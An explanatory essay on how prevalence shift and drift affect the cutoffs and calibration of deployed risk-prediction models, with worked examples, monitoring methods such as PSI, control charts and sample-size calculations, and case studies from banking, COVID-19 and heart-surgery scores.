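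Bank staff sampled cases just below the line and found that the caps on the searches were excluding suspicious activity. In 2009 they reported that 17 of 47 such cases had led to a suspicious activity report, the form that banks must file with the government. By late 2011 the rate averaged between 30% and 80% across the four searches they tested. A report means that the bank found the activity suspicious, not that anyone had committed a crime. Staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had only about 30 investigators, and in April 2012 it stopped the testing instead.

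*Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, concluded that the bank had kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people. The bank later reviewed part of the period and filed 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million of suspicious activity it had missed because of suppressed alerts. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

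A new anti-money-laundering officer, who joined in July 2012, ordered the bank to stop limiting the number of transaction-score alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced the fixed number with fixed score cutoffs. But it chose cutoffs that would reproduce the old limit of about 500 alerts a month, so it still reviewed about as many alerts as before, though the monthly count now varied between 380 and 610.

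Banks have a legal duty to report suspicious transactions, which limits how far a staff shortage can excuse missing one. A clinic that offers optional check-ups has more freedom to match the number of flags to its staff. But it can use the same test of reviewing a few cases just below the cutoff each week to see what a fixed flag rate leaves out.

### Hybrid rules

Many systems combine a cutoff with a limit on the number of flags. Wong and colleagues limited the Epic Sepsis Model to one alert per patient per day, which prevents repeat alerts but doesn't limit the total. A cap on the total has a bigger effect. If the imaginary service keeps its cutoff of 1.64 but raises at most 650 flags a week, it behaves like a fixed cutoff in the quiet period and like a fixed flag rate in the outbreak.

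The number of true cases caught also depends on which flags the cap removes. In the outbreak, 950 cases clear the cutoff. If the service keeps the 650 highest scores, it catches 419 true cases. If it takes cases in order of arrival until it reaches the cap, and true cases arrive evenly through the week, it catches about 328 and misses 272. A manager who sees only the number of flags raised can't tell a week when 651 cases cleared the cutoff from one when 5,000 did. The service can avoid this by also counting the cases above the cutoff that it did not flag.

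Another hybrid turns scores into percentiles and ranks everyone again at regular intervals, as the US Veterans Health Administration does with its Care Assessment Needs score. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found that the PPV at the 90th percentile fell from 18.3% to 14.3% as the base rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%.

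If an institution converts scores with an old ranking table, the system works as a fixed cutoff until somebody updates the table. Each update moves the underlying cutoff, although the official threshold is still the "90th percentile" and nobody has decided to change it. A patient can drop below the line because other people's scores have risen, even if her own health is the same or worse. The share of people above the 90th percentile is no use for monitoring, because it is always about one in ten. To detect a change, the institution has to keep the original scores and check which one corresponds to the 90th percentile after each update.

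An institution can also keep its cutoff fixed as long as the number of flags stays within a permitted range. Suppose the imaginary service allows 500 to 800 flags a week. The base rate can then double to 4%, and missed cases can double from 40 to 80, without the count exceeding the upper limit. A falling base rate would never push the count below the lower limit, because the service would raise 500 false flags a week even with no true cases.

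If staff respond to a count outside the band by moving the cutoff until the count is back inside, they treat an outbreak and a faulty machine the same way. In the outbreak, tightening the cutoff to bring 950 flags down to 800 raises missed cases from 120 to about 146. But tightening it would be the right correction if a new machine had inflated everyone's score.

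## Correcting scores and cutoffs for a new base rate

An institution that knows how far its base rate has moved, and is confident that nothing else has changed, can calculate the right correction. The rule is short:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a risk of 20% is odds of 0.25. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula. A case's odds, like the ratio of true to false flags, are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, and the formula works because a prevalence shift changes only the base-rate odds. Elkan points out that the old score and the old base rate determine the likelihood ratio, so nobody needs to know how common such cases are among true cases or non-cases.

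Suppose the imaginary service adopts a stricter rule than before and acts only when the real risk is at least 20%. By Elkan's analysis, that is the right threshold if a missed case is four times as bad as a false flag. The service's scores are calibrated at a base rate of 2%, so its cutoff is 0.20. The base rate then rises to 6%:

- The base-rate odds rise from 2/98 (0.0204) to 6/94 (0.0638), which is 3.13 times as high.
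- A real risk of 20% is still odds of 0.25.
- Dividing 0.25 by 3.13 gives 0.080, the odds that the old score implies for such a case.
- Odds of 0.080 are a probability of about 0.074.

The cutoff on the old score therefore has to fall from 0.20 to about 0.074. If the service leaves it at 0.20, it will act only when the real risk is above about 44%. With the same bell curves as before, lowering the cutoff adds about 98 true flags a week and about 230 false ones. That is 2.3 false flags for each extra true case, fewer than the four the service was willing to accept.

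The service could instead correct every score and leave the cutoff at 0.20, which would flag the same people. But if the technical team corrects the scores and a manager separately lowers the cutoff to 0.074, the service will have adjusted twice for the same change and will start acting on real risks as low as 7.4%.

The correction requires an accurate estimate of the new base rate and scores that were accurate at the old one. If the service believes the base rate has risen to 4% when it is really 6%, it will set the cutoff at about 0.11 and act only when the real risk reaches about 28%. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple and popular type of model, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so he recommends finding their cutoff by trial on real data.

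### Estimating the new base rate without outcomes

Outcomes usually arrive late, so an institution may have to estimate its new base rate from the scores alone. Lipton and colleagues (2018) proposed doing this with a confusion matrix, the table of how often a system flags true cases and non-cases. The institution measures sensitivity and the false positive rate on old cases with known outcomes, counts the flags among the new cases, and solves for the base rate that would produce that many. With two possible answers, the solution is:

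estimated base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the outbreak, the service's original cutoff of 1.64 produced 950 flags from 10,000 cases. The estimated base rate is (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 6%. This method uses only the flags, so it works even when the scores are badly calibrated.

The base rate estimate is sensitive to small errors in the confusion matrix when true cases are rare. If the real false positive rate is 6% and the service assumes it is 5%, an ordinary week at a base rate of 2% produces 748 flags and an estimate of 3.3%. A margin of error based only on the number of new cases does not account for this error. Evans and colleagues make the same point about estimated base rates in general. They recommend resampling both the old and the new data, and retraining the classifier each time, to see how much the estimate varies.

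Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores themselves. Their method is a form of expectation-maximization, a general technique that alternates between two estimates until they agree:

1. Start with the old base rate as a first guess.
2. Apply the odds correction to every new case's old score, using the current guess.
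3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

A simplified version of the outbreak example shows how the guess changes with each round. Suppose the service has only two scores, 24.6% for flagged cases and 0.43% for unflagged ones, which were the real risks in each group at the old base rate. With 950 flagged and 9,050 unflagged cases, the first average is 2.7%. Correcting the scores for a base rate of 2.7% and averaging again gives 3.5%, and the next two rounds give 4.1% and 4.7%. After a dozen rounds, the guess is within 0.1 percentage points of 6%.

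This matches the confusion matrix's answer because both methods used the same information. With a full range of scores, expectation-maximization can also use the difference between a case that barely clears the cutoff and one far above it, but it needs the old scores to be calibrated. In a 2001 paper, Latinne and colleagues applied the procedure to a simple model that labelled maps from remote sensing data and reported a 5.8% increase in its classification rate.

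### When the inputs shift too

Both methods assume that true cases and non-cases each look as they did before. If a new machine adds half a point to every score while the base rate stays at 2%, the service raises about 1,418 flags. The confusion-matrix formula attributes all the extra flags to a rise in disease and estimates the base rate at about 12%.

A service that wants to keep its original trade-off between errors would then lower its cutoff from 1.64 to about 0.87, when it should have raised it to 2.14. False flags would rise from 1,236 a week to about 3,480, and the service would catch only about 15 more true cases. Here, an automatic correction does far more harm than leaving the cutoff alone.

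If the machine lowers everybody's score by half a point, the formula gives a base rate of minus 2.9%. A negative base rate is impossible, so it is at least obvious that something besides the base rate has changed. Expectation-maximization can't reveal the problem this way, because its estimate is an average of probabilities, which can't be negative.

A change in the mix of cases causes a smaller error. In the earlier example where every extra case in the outbreak was mild, the service raises 890 flags and the formula gives 5.2% instead of 6%. If every extra case is severe, it gives 6.8%. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes handling such changes by dividing each class into unknown subclasses and estimating how common each has become. But this method assumes that only the subclass frequencies change, which isn't true of a new machine.

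Neither method can detect a change in outcomes that doesn't affect the inputs. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients who look as sick as before, their scores stay the same, and so does the estimated base rate.

### Recalibrating on observed outcomes

Once some outcomes are known, an institution can fit the correction to them directly. The three usual methods differ in how much they let the scores change.

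Intercept-only recalibration multiplies every case's odds by the same number, or equivalently adds a constant to their logarithm. The odds correction is a special case in which that number comes from the base rates. When the institution has outcome data, it instead chooses the number that makes the total predicted risk match the number of events observed. This method estimates only one quantity, so it needs the fewest outcomes of the three.

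Slope-and-intercept recalibration also multiplies the log odds by a second number, the slope. A slope below 1 pulls extreme predictions toward the middle, which helps when a model is too confident at both ends. Estimating the slope requires true cases across a range of scores.

Isotonic regression sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever a higher-scoring group had a lower proportion of true cases than the one below it. The estimated risk then rises in steps and never falls as the score rises. This can correct distortions that a slope can't, but every step needs enough outcomes, and the highest scores often have very few. Cases on the same step also get identical scores, so if a service flags the top 6.5%, the cutoff may fall in the middle of a large group of ties.

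*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the simplest method. The paper's model predicts which children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the arteries, have medium or giant aneurysms in the arteries of the heart. These aneurysms affected 2.4% of the children at a hospital in Suzhou (55 of 2,334) and 9.7% at one in Fuzhou (43 of 443).

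If the two hospitals differed only in their base rates, a given child's odds of an aneurysm would be about 4.5 times as high in Fuzhou as in Suzhou. A model calibrated in Suzhou would give a risk of 5% to a Fuzhou child whose real risk was about 19%. The actual model instead overestimated risk at both hospitals, because Zhang and colleagues had raised the share of positive cases in its training data to 49%. The number of aneurysms observed was about 5% of the number predicted in Suzhou and 21% of the number predicted in Fuzhou.

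Zhang and colleagues then adjusted the intercept separately for each hospital. Predicted and observed totals matched afterwards, but fitting an intercept guarantees this for the patients used to fit it. The confidence interval for the ratio of observed to predicted cases in Fuzhou, 0.66 to 1.53, is a better guide to the correction's precision. The correction also left the slope in Fuzhou at about 0.7, so the model still overestimated risks above 20%. The AUC there stayed at 0.689.

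### Tests under simulated shifts

*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), the journal version of the study by Godau and colleagues, proposes that a hospital estimate its new prevalences from its own images, without labelling them, and adjust the trained classifier to match. Using 30 medical image tasks, the researchers found that such estimates can be accurate and reliable, and they concluded that the adjustment could lead to better decisions than current practice. These results are encouraging for a hospital where prevalence has changed but the scanners and patients haven't.

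*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, preprint, October 2026) suggests that calibration before a shift can matter more than correction after it. Iqbal and colleagues tested models that take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. One was Jev, a commercial model that can do such tasks without being trained on them, so it has no old base rate to correct from. In place of that base rate, they used Jev's average prediction on a set of development texts.

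The researchers resampled five public datasets to change how common each answer was, then ran expectation-maximization on Jev's probabilities. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, with no significant effect on the other three datasets. On hate speech, the gap was 27.1 points without correction and 25.4 with it. Calibrating Jev on labelled texts before running expectation-maximization reduced the gap to 7.1 points.

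More surprisingly, when Iqbal and colleagues started the method from the true share of each answer in the old data, the gap on financial news rose to 17.2 points, from 10.7 with no correction. The likely reason is that Jev was biased toward certain answers and the method treated that bias as a change in the base rate. Institutions that buy a model could easily make the mistake of starting from the true shares, because they often know their own past base rate better than the one implied by the model's scores.

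Iqbal and colleagues also tested fixed cutoffs on the models' confidence. They set each cutoff so that the system would accept 80% of its answers on the development texts and, in a real application, send the rest to a person. Across 200 moderate shifts, the average error rate among Jev's accepted answers on financial news rose only from 20.5% to 20.9%. But a single shift could raise Jev's error rate by as much as 22 points on hate speech. An institution experiences one shift at a time, so it could see a large increase in errors even when the average barely changes. Iqbal and colleagues describe their simulations as an optimistic case for prior correction, because resampling leaves each kind of text unchanged.

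### COVID-19 models that updated themselves

Real records are a harder test because treatments, patients and the virus can all change at once. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, used records from 34,912 COVID-19 patients at 12 New York hospitals. They trained models on patients admitted before April 23, 2020, to predict 28-day survival, and tested them on 25,677 patients admitted over the next two years. The death rate fell from 23% among the early patients to about 11% among the later ones.

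Without updates, the main model's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.772 to 0.758, but its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, rose from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points. Over a wide range of cutoffs, using the model would have led to worse decisions than treating everybody or treating nobody, whichever was better.

Levy and colleagues then simulated a model with automatic calibration checks. The simulation measured calibration error in the most recent 2,000 patients, repeated the measurement every 500 patients, and updated the model whenever the error exceeded 3 points. Each update was delayed until the patients' 28-day outcomes would have been known. Without this delay, the results looked better than any hospital could have achieved.

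| Update method | Calibration error (percentage points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 0.758 |
| Intercept only | 2.1 | 0.753 |
| Intercept and slope | 1.6 | 0.755 |
| New weights, same predictors | 1.4 | 0.749 |
| New weights and predictors | 1.9 | 0.758 |

Changing the intercept alone achieved about 95% of the improvement from changing both intercept and slope. Even so, more than the base rate may have changed. Better treatment and vaccination can lower the risk of a patient who looks just as sick on admission, which is a concept shift. Changing the intercept can correct for that too if the risk falls by a similar factor for everyone. Levy and colleagues could make this correction because they had outcome data. The two methods that work without outcomes would have missed the part of the change that didn't affect patients' scores.

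The simulation may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Levy and colleagues chose the window size and the 3-point trigger by rerunning the simulation on data up to November 2021, which includes most of the test period. The hospitals had used an earlier version of the calculator extensively, but the updating ran only on stored records. The window also requires a steady supply of patients. At a death rate of 11%, 2,000 patients include about 220 deaths, and a small hospital might take years to record that many.

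### Cutoffs that retraining invalidates

The model can also change while the cutoff stays fixed. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), a paper about maintaining machine-learning systems at Google, Sculley and colleagues warned that a cutoff set by hand may no longer be valid once the model is retrained on new data.

This could happen even to a careful institution. In the worked example, the service correctly lowers its cutoff from 0.20 to 0.074 by hand during the outbreak. A few months later, with the base rate still at 6%, engineers retrain the model on outbreak data. The new scores are calibrated at 6%, so a score of 0.074 now means a real risk of 7.4%, and the cutoff should go back to 0.20. If nobody raises it, weekly flags rise from about 800 to about 1,380. The service finds about 70 more true cases a week but raises about 510 more false flags. That is roughly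 seven additional false flags for each additional true case, when the service had decided to accept only four.

Changes to the training data can have a much larger effect. Engineers often balance the training set by copying rare cases or discarding common ones, as Zhang and colleagues did. Suppose the service's engineers retrain on data that are half positive, and the institution keeps a cutoff of 5%. At a real base rate of 2%, a score of 5% from the new model corresponds to a real risk of about 0.1%, and the service flags nearly half of all cases. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and accounting for the costs of errors when choosing the cutoff.

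Sculley and colleagues suggested that the system could relearn its cutoff from held-out data after each update. That works if someone has specified a target. "Act at a real risk of 20%" and "flag 650 cases a week" both still make sense as targets after retraining, but they can lead to very different cutoffs. If the service has stored only the cutoff itself, 0.074, its engineers can't tell which target it was meant to achieve, or that it was a correction for an outbreak.

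## Detecting drift before outcomes are known

All of these corrections begin with somebody noticing that something has changed, and the evidence for that comes in stages. The inputs are available as soon as the system scores a case, so a hospital can see the same day that more records than usual lack a blood test. The scores are available a moment later. A single day's flags are a noisy signal, but a week's count is usually enough to compare with past weeks. (Breast-screening programmes use their recall rate, the share of women they call back for further tests, in a similar way.)

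Staff complaints may follow within days or weeks, but most are about false alarms. Confirmed outcomes come later, and only they show directly whether the flags were right. Calibration is usually checked last, because comparing predicted with observed risk requires a batch of outcomes.

### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI), which lenders have long used to check credit scores, measures how far a distribution has moved. An analyst divides the scores into bands, finds the share of cases in each band in an old period and a new one, and calculates:

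PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is 0 if the shares are identical and increases as they differ more. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 indicate stability and values above 0.25 indicate a major change. The same formula works for a single input, such as patients' ages.

The table shows it applied to the imaginary service, using the bell curves from the earlier examples. The new machine adds half a point to everybody's score.

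| Score | Usual week | Outbreak (base rate 6%) | New machine (base rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 49.0% | 47.0% | 30.2% |
| 0 to 1 | 33.6% | 32.5% | 37.6% |
| 1 to 1.64 | 10.9% | 11.0% | 18.0% |
| 1.64 and above | 6.5% | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| PSI against usual week | | 0.013 | 0.19 |

In the outbreak, the top band contributes (0.095 − 0.065) × ln(0.095 / 0.065), or 0.0114, and the other three bands together add about 0.001. The total of about 0.012 counts as no change under the rule of thumb, although the service now misses three times as many people. True cases are so rare that even tripling them barely changes the overall distribution.

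The problem is more with the rule of thumb than with the index, because a fixed alarm level of 0.1 does not account for sample size. With 10,000 cases in four bands, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.0003, so 0.013 is strong evidence of a change. With 200 cases, chance alone would produce about 0.015.

### Control charts and rolling calibration checks

A control chart plots a number over time with limits around its usual value, and staff investigate when a point falls outside them. The imaginary service averages 650 flags a week. If cases are independent, the standard deviation is about 25. Limits are usually set three standard deviations from the average, which here gives 576 and 724. Both the quiet period (538 flags) and the outbreak (950) fall outside these limits. Chance alone would produce a false alarm about once in 370 weeks.

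Real weeks vary more than that because of holidays, staffing and changes in who uses the service. If the standard deviation from past records were 60, the limits would be 470 and 830, and the quiet period would fall within them. A service that holds its flag rate fixed would have to chart its cutoff instead.

These charts are slow to detect small changes. If the base rate rose from 2% to 2.5%, the average week would have about 688 flags, and the chart with the narrow limits would take about 13 weeks on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum chart is faster because it adds up small excesses. For example, staff could keep a running total, adding the number of flags above 662 each week or subtracting the shortfall, but never going below zero. They would investigate when the total passed 123. This method would take about six weeks to raise an alarm, with no more false alarms than before.

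Control charts can also detect changes in the images themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tested this in simulated 60-day monitoring periods with 100 images a day. The charts detected a switch from chest X-rays to other kinds of X-ray, from adults to children, and from one hospital dataset to another. A radiologist might well notice changes this large without a chart.

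A rolling calibration check compares the number of positives predicted with the number observed among the most recent cases with known outcomes. Levy and colleagues used windows of 2,000 COVID-19 patients. In the simplified two-score version of the outbreak, the service would predict about 55 positives among 2,000 cases but observe 120. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the check can't begin until the outcomes are known.

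### Late and hidden outcomes

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives typical delays before outcomes were known for four systems at a Russian medical centre. Staff learned within one to three days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but a sepsis diagnosis took three to 14 days to appear in the data. Outcomes for a model based on scans took one to four weeks, and confirmed diagnoses in outpatient clinics took two to eight weeks. With an eight-week delay, the imaginary service would miss about 640 more people than usual in an outbreak before the first week's outcomes were complete.

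Positive and negative outcomes may also become known at different speeds. A doctor can record a sepsis diagnosis on the day they make it, but a patient counts as free of sepsis only once the period for developing it has passed. A monitor that counts every patient without a diagnosis as a non-case will underestimate the base rate for the most recent weeks.

Some outcomes are never known because acting on a flag hides what would have happened otherwise. When a bank declines a payment, the payment has no later history to show whether it was fraudulent. If early treatment keeps a patient from deteriorating, the record looks the same as one from a false alarm.

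Suppose the imaginary service predicts deterioration, and treatment prevents it in half of the 160 true cases that the service flags each week. The records will show 80 true flags and 570 false ones. The PPV will appear to be 12.3% instead of 24.6%, and the sensitivity 67% instead of 80%. The model will also seem to predict too many deteriorations, with 200 expected and 120 observed. If engineers recalibrate it to match the observed count, its scores will fall, and some patients will no longer get early treatment.

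ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023) describes a simulation of this problem with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of entering intensive care. The researchers found that using such a model could worsen its own later performance and that of other models. A hospital that acts on one model's flags can therefore distort the records another model uses.

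Hidden outcomes can also make a system look better. If half of the 40 people the service misses each week never get a diagnosis, its apparent sensitivity rises from 80% to 89%. An institution can correct this error by investigating a random sample of unflagged cases. To learn about flagged cases, a bank can approve a small random share of the payments it would normally decline, but a hospital cannot reasonably withhold sepsis treatment to check its model.

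### How many cases a monitor needs

Now suppose the imaginary service has a base rate of 1%. Of 10,000 cases a week, it flags 80 of the 100 true ones and 495 others, so its PPV is 13.9%. To detect a change in a proportion from p₀ to p₁, it needs a sample of roughly:

n = [(a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. The value of *a* sets the false-alarm rate, which is one in 20 checks at 1.645 and one in 1,000 at 3.09.

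| Change to detect | Cases to check | One false alarm in 20 | One false alarm in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV falls from 13.9% to 10% | Flagged cases | 440 | 1,140 |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% | All cases, flagged or not | 10,900 | 26,300 |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% | Random sample of unflagged cases only | 13,500 | 32,100 |

The fall in PPV is easy to detect, because the 440 flags needed arrive in less than a week and staff review them anyway. A change in sensitivity is much harder to detect. The calculation needs only 109 true cases, but at a base rate of 1%, finding them takes about 10,900 cases. A clinic with 500 cases a week would need 22 weeks, plus the delay before outcomes arrive.

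The last row assumes that nobody learns what happened to unflagged people unless staff investigate them. About 0.21% of them are true cases at first, rising to 0.32% when sensitivity falls. These figures assume that the base rate is still 1%, since a higher base rate would also raise the percentage. Most hospitals could not investigate the 13,500 people needed to tell the two percentages apart, and for this reason alone a drop in sensitivity can easily go undetected.

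Hidden outcomes also slow the PPV check. If a bank with the same numbers approved a random 2% of its flagged payments, it would learn about 12 outcomes a week and need about 38 weeks to collect 440.

A false-alarm rate of one in 20 means two or three false alarms a year for each signal that staff check weekly. With six signals, staff would get about 16 a year. If real drift begins in one week out of 100, and the monitor detects it 80% of the time, only 13.9% of its alarms will be correct, which is the same PPV as the service's own flags because the calculation is the same.

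Setting the monitor's own alarm threshold is therefore also a problem. Lu, Lu and colleagues note that designers of drift detectors usually choose one threshold, to balance false alarms against late detection, and apply it everywhere. They prove that a threshold that adapts over time can outperform any single fixed one.

### Nine years of calibration drift

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) studied slow drift in seven models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, they trained the models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions over the next nine years. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the AUC stayed at around 0.75 while the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. All seven models increasingly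 overestimated risk.

If the base rate had been the only change, a predicted risk of 10% would have meant a real risk of about 8% by the end. But patients also became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. Davis and colleagues strongly linked the growing overprediction to the falling rate of kidney injury, and linked differences between the models to changes in how the predictors related to the outcome. The random forest and the neural network stayed better calibrated than the regressions. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports stable AUCs and worsening calibration for death within 30 days as well.

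Annual AUC checks would have missed this drift for nine years. If one false alarm in 20 checks is acceptable, about 1,800 patients with known outcomes would be enough to detect the full fall in the rate of kidney injury.

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, built a monitor for this kind of change. It updates a calibration curve with each new outcome and compares errors within a window of recent cases, adapting the window's length to the data. When the errors grow, it raises an alarm and suggests which recent cases to use for an update. In simulations, most of the suggested cases came from after the drift had begun. The system compares predictions with outcomes as these become available (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2020), so it can replace a yearly review with a continuous one but can't give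 a warning before the outcomes are known.

A model's AUC can fall over time. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained models on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on patients up to 2017–2019. For sepsis, the AUC dropped by up to 0.090. Of 100 typical patients, 11 would have sepsis, and the old model would miss one more of them than it used to. By the calculation above, a hospital would need many such groups of 100 before it could tell the extra misses from chance.

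Even a confirmed outcome can mislead a monitor if its definition changes. In *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning*, Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues (2022) simulated several kinds of drift with 112,972 patient encounters from four hospitals. When the simulation switched from an older definition of sepsis to a newer one, at most steps the model performed worse if retrained on a mixture of old and new labels than if not retrained. Once they relabelled all the data, retraining raised the final AUC from 0.852 to 0.877.

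Rahmani and colleagues simulated a major event such as COVID-19. The unchanged model ended with an AUC of 0.811 and the retrained one with 0.868. They concluded that retraining every couple of months, or after several thousand patients, would probably be enough for sepsis models. However, a second type of model gave mixed results. The researchers also worked for Dascena, which had a commercial interest in such models.

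### Whether input alarms predict worse performance

An alarm based on inputs or scores would remove the need to wait for outcomes if it went off when the model was making more errors. Experiments on medical images have produced conflicting results about how often this happens.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The monitored model classified X-rays for 14 conditions. One monitor compared compressed versions of the images, another compared the model's outputs, and a third combined the two. The combined monitor detected the first COVID-19 wave, with a delay, while the average AUC hardly changed.

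Kore and colleagues then changed the mix of patients artificially. The combined monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Detection also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 images it detected none of the increases they tried. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

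The researchers conclude that performance figures alone are a poor way to detect drift. That's true, but their results also raise the possibility that many drift alarms don't reflect any loss of performance. The AUC can't resolve this, because a pure prevalence shift wouldn't change it. The researchers also tried precision (another name for PPV), recall (sensitivity) and other measures, and found all of them less sensitive to drift than the monitors. But averages over 14 conditions can hide changes in individual ones. When the researchers increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while results for individual conditions were more sensitive.

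In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that an alarm can be irrelevant. They altered two public chest X-ray models' internal representations of each image in ways that mathematically could not affect the models' outputs. A monitor on the representations raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor on the outputs raised none.

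They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. The change in the average output best predicted how much the models' probabilities would worsen. The representation signals predicted this no better than guessing the average loss every time, although one of them best predicted losses in AUC.

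Badea and colleagues used artificial changes and two weak models, neither of which reached the minimum AUC of 0.75 they had set. The experiment with unchanged outputs doesn't depend on model quality, but the alarm percentages might be quite different in a hospital.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, by contrast, tested a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The tests used images from a different equipment manufacturer, from younger or older patients, and from a different department. A monitor detected these changes, and the model's AUC fell in every case. The effect was strongest for a new manufacturer and weaker for a new department.

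The disagreement probably comes partly from the size and type of the changes. Replacing every image with one from another manufacturer is a much harsher test than the gradual arrival of COVID-19 patients among many others. The choice of performance measure also matters, as the results from Badea and colleagues show. Input alarms can also miss a real loss, as in the imaginary service, where the outbreak had a PSI of only 0.013.

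An input alarm is therefore a reason to check some cases, but it is a poor basis for moving the cutoff. Where outcomes are slow or expensive to obtain, Kore and colleagues similarly recommend using drift alarms to decide when to pay for labels and retest the model.

### A longitudinal study of four deployed systems

Kopanitsa followed four systems in routine use for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or cutoffs. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. The table shows the AUC and calibration slope before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme.

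| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The paper concludes that calibration drift was an early and consistent failure. Systems A and B support this well, since their slopes fell clearly in the first six months while their AUCs hardly moved. System D does not, because its AUC had already dropped by 0.03 in that period while the confidence interval for its slope still included 1.

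Kopanitsa also found that calibration worsened as more inputs went missing or arrived late. In systems A and B, the missing items included recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. Missing or late inputs are a plausible cause of poor calibration, and a hospital could monitor them without waiting for outcomes. But the paper reports an association, and both problems could have grown over time for unrelated reasons. The signals changed "before or alongside" performance, which is weaker evidence for an early warning than if they had consistently changed first.

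The study has one author and comes from one institution, and the systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check the results. The data are monthly, so each system provides at most 24 time points, which is few for confidence intervals as narrow as the paper's. Kopanitsa describes the work as a conceptual and methodological contribution rather than a "definitive empirical evaluation" of particular systems.

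It also provides little evidence about prevalence shift, because each system's base rate varied by less than one percentage point. Its tables don't give the PPV or sensitivity at the fixed cutoffs, so they don't show how many more patients the systems missed or wrongly flagged as calibration worsened.

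## Risk scores in use: slow change and the COVID-19 shock

The EuroSCORE, a model dating from 1999, predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. It stayed in daily use while surgery became much safer and the base rate of these deaths fell substantially.

### Heart surgery and the EuroSCORE

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarizes how one version of the model, the logistic EuroSCORE, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

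| | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Actual deaths / predicted deaths | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, with no downward trend. But suppose a hospital held a special review before operating on anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. If the model overpredicted by the same factor at every level of risk, that threshold would have corresponded to an actual risk of about 7% in 2001 and below 4% in 2011.

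The base rate fell by almost a third, but the average predicted risk rose by two percentage points. A pure prevalence shift of this kind would have lowered the average prediction a little. Surgeons were operating on patients who looked sicker, and fewer of those patients died. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may explain both changes, because they save lives and may also make surgeons more willing to accept risky patients. If the average prediction had stayed at 5.6%, the ratio in the last row would have fallen only to 0.50.

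An ageing population can't fully explain the rising scores. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers a complete national series from 2002 to 2016, reports the same pattern within the 70 to 79 age group. Their average logistic EuroSCORE rose from 7.9 to 10.6 while deaths fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

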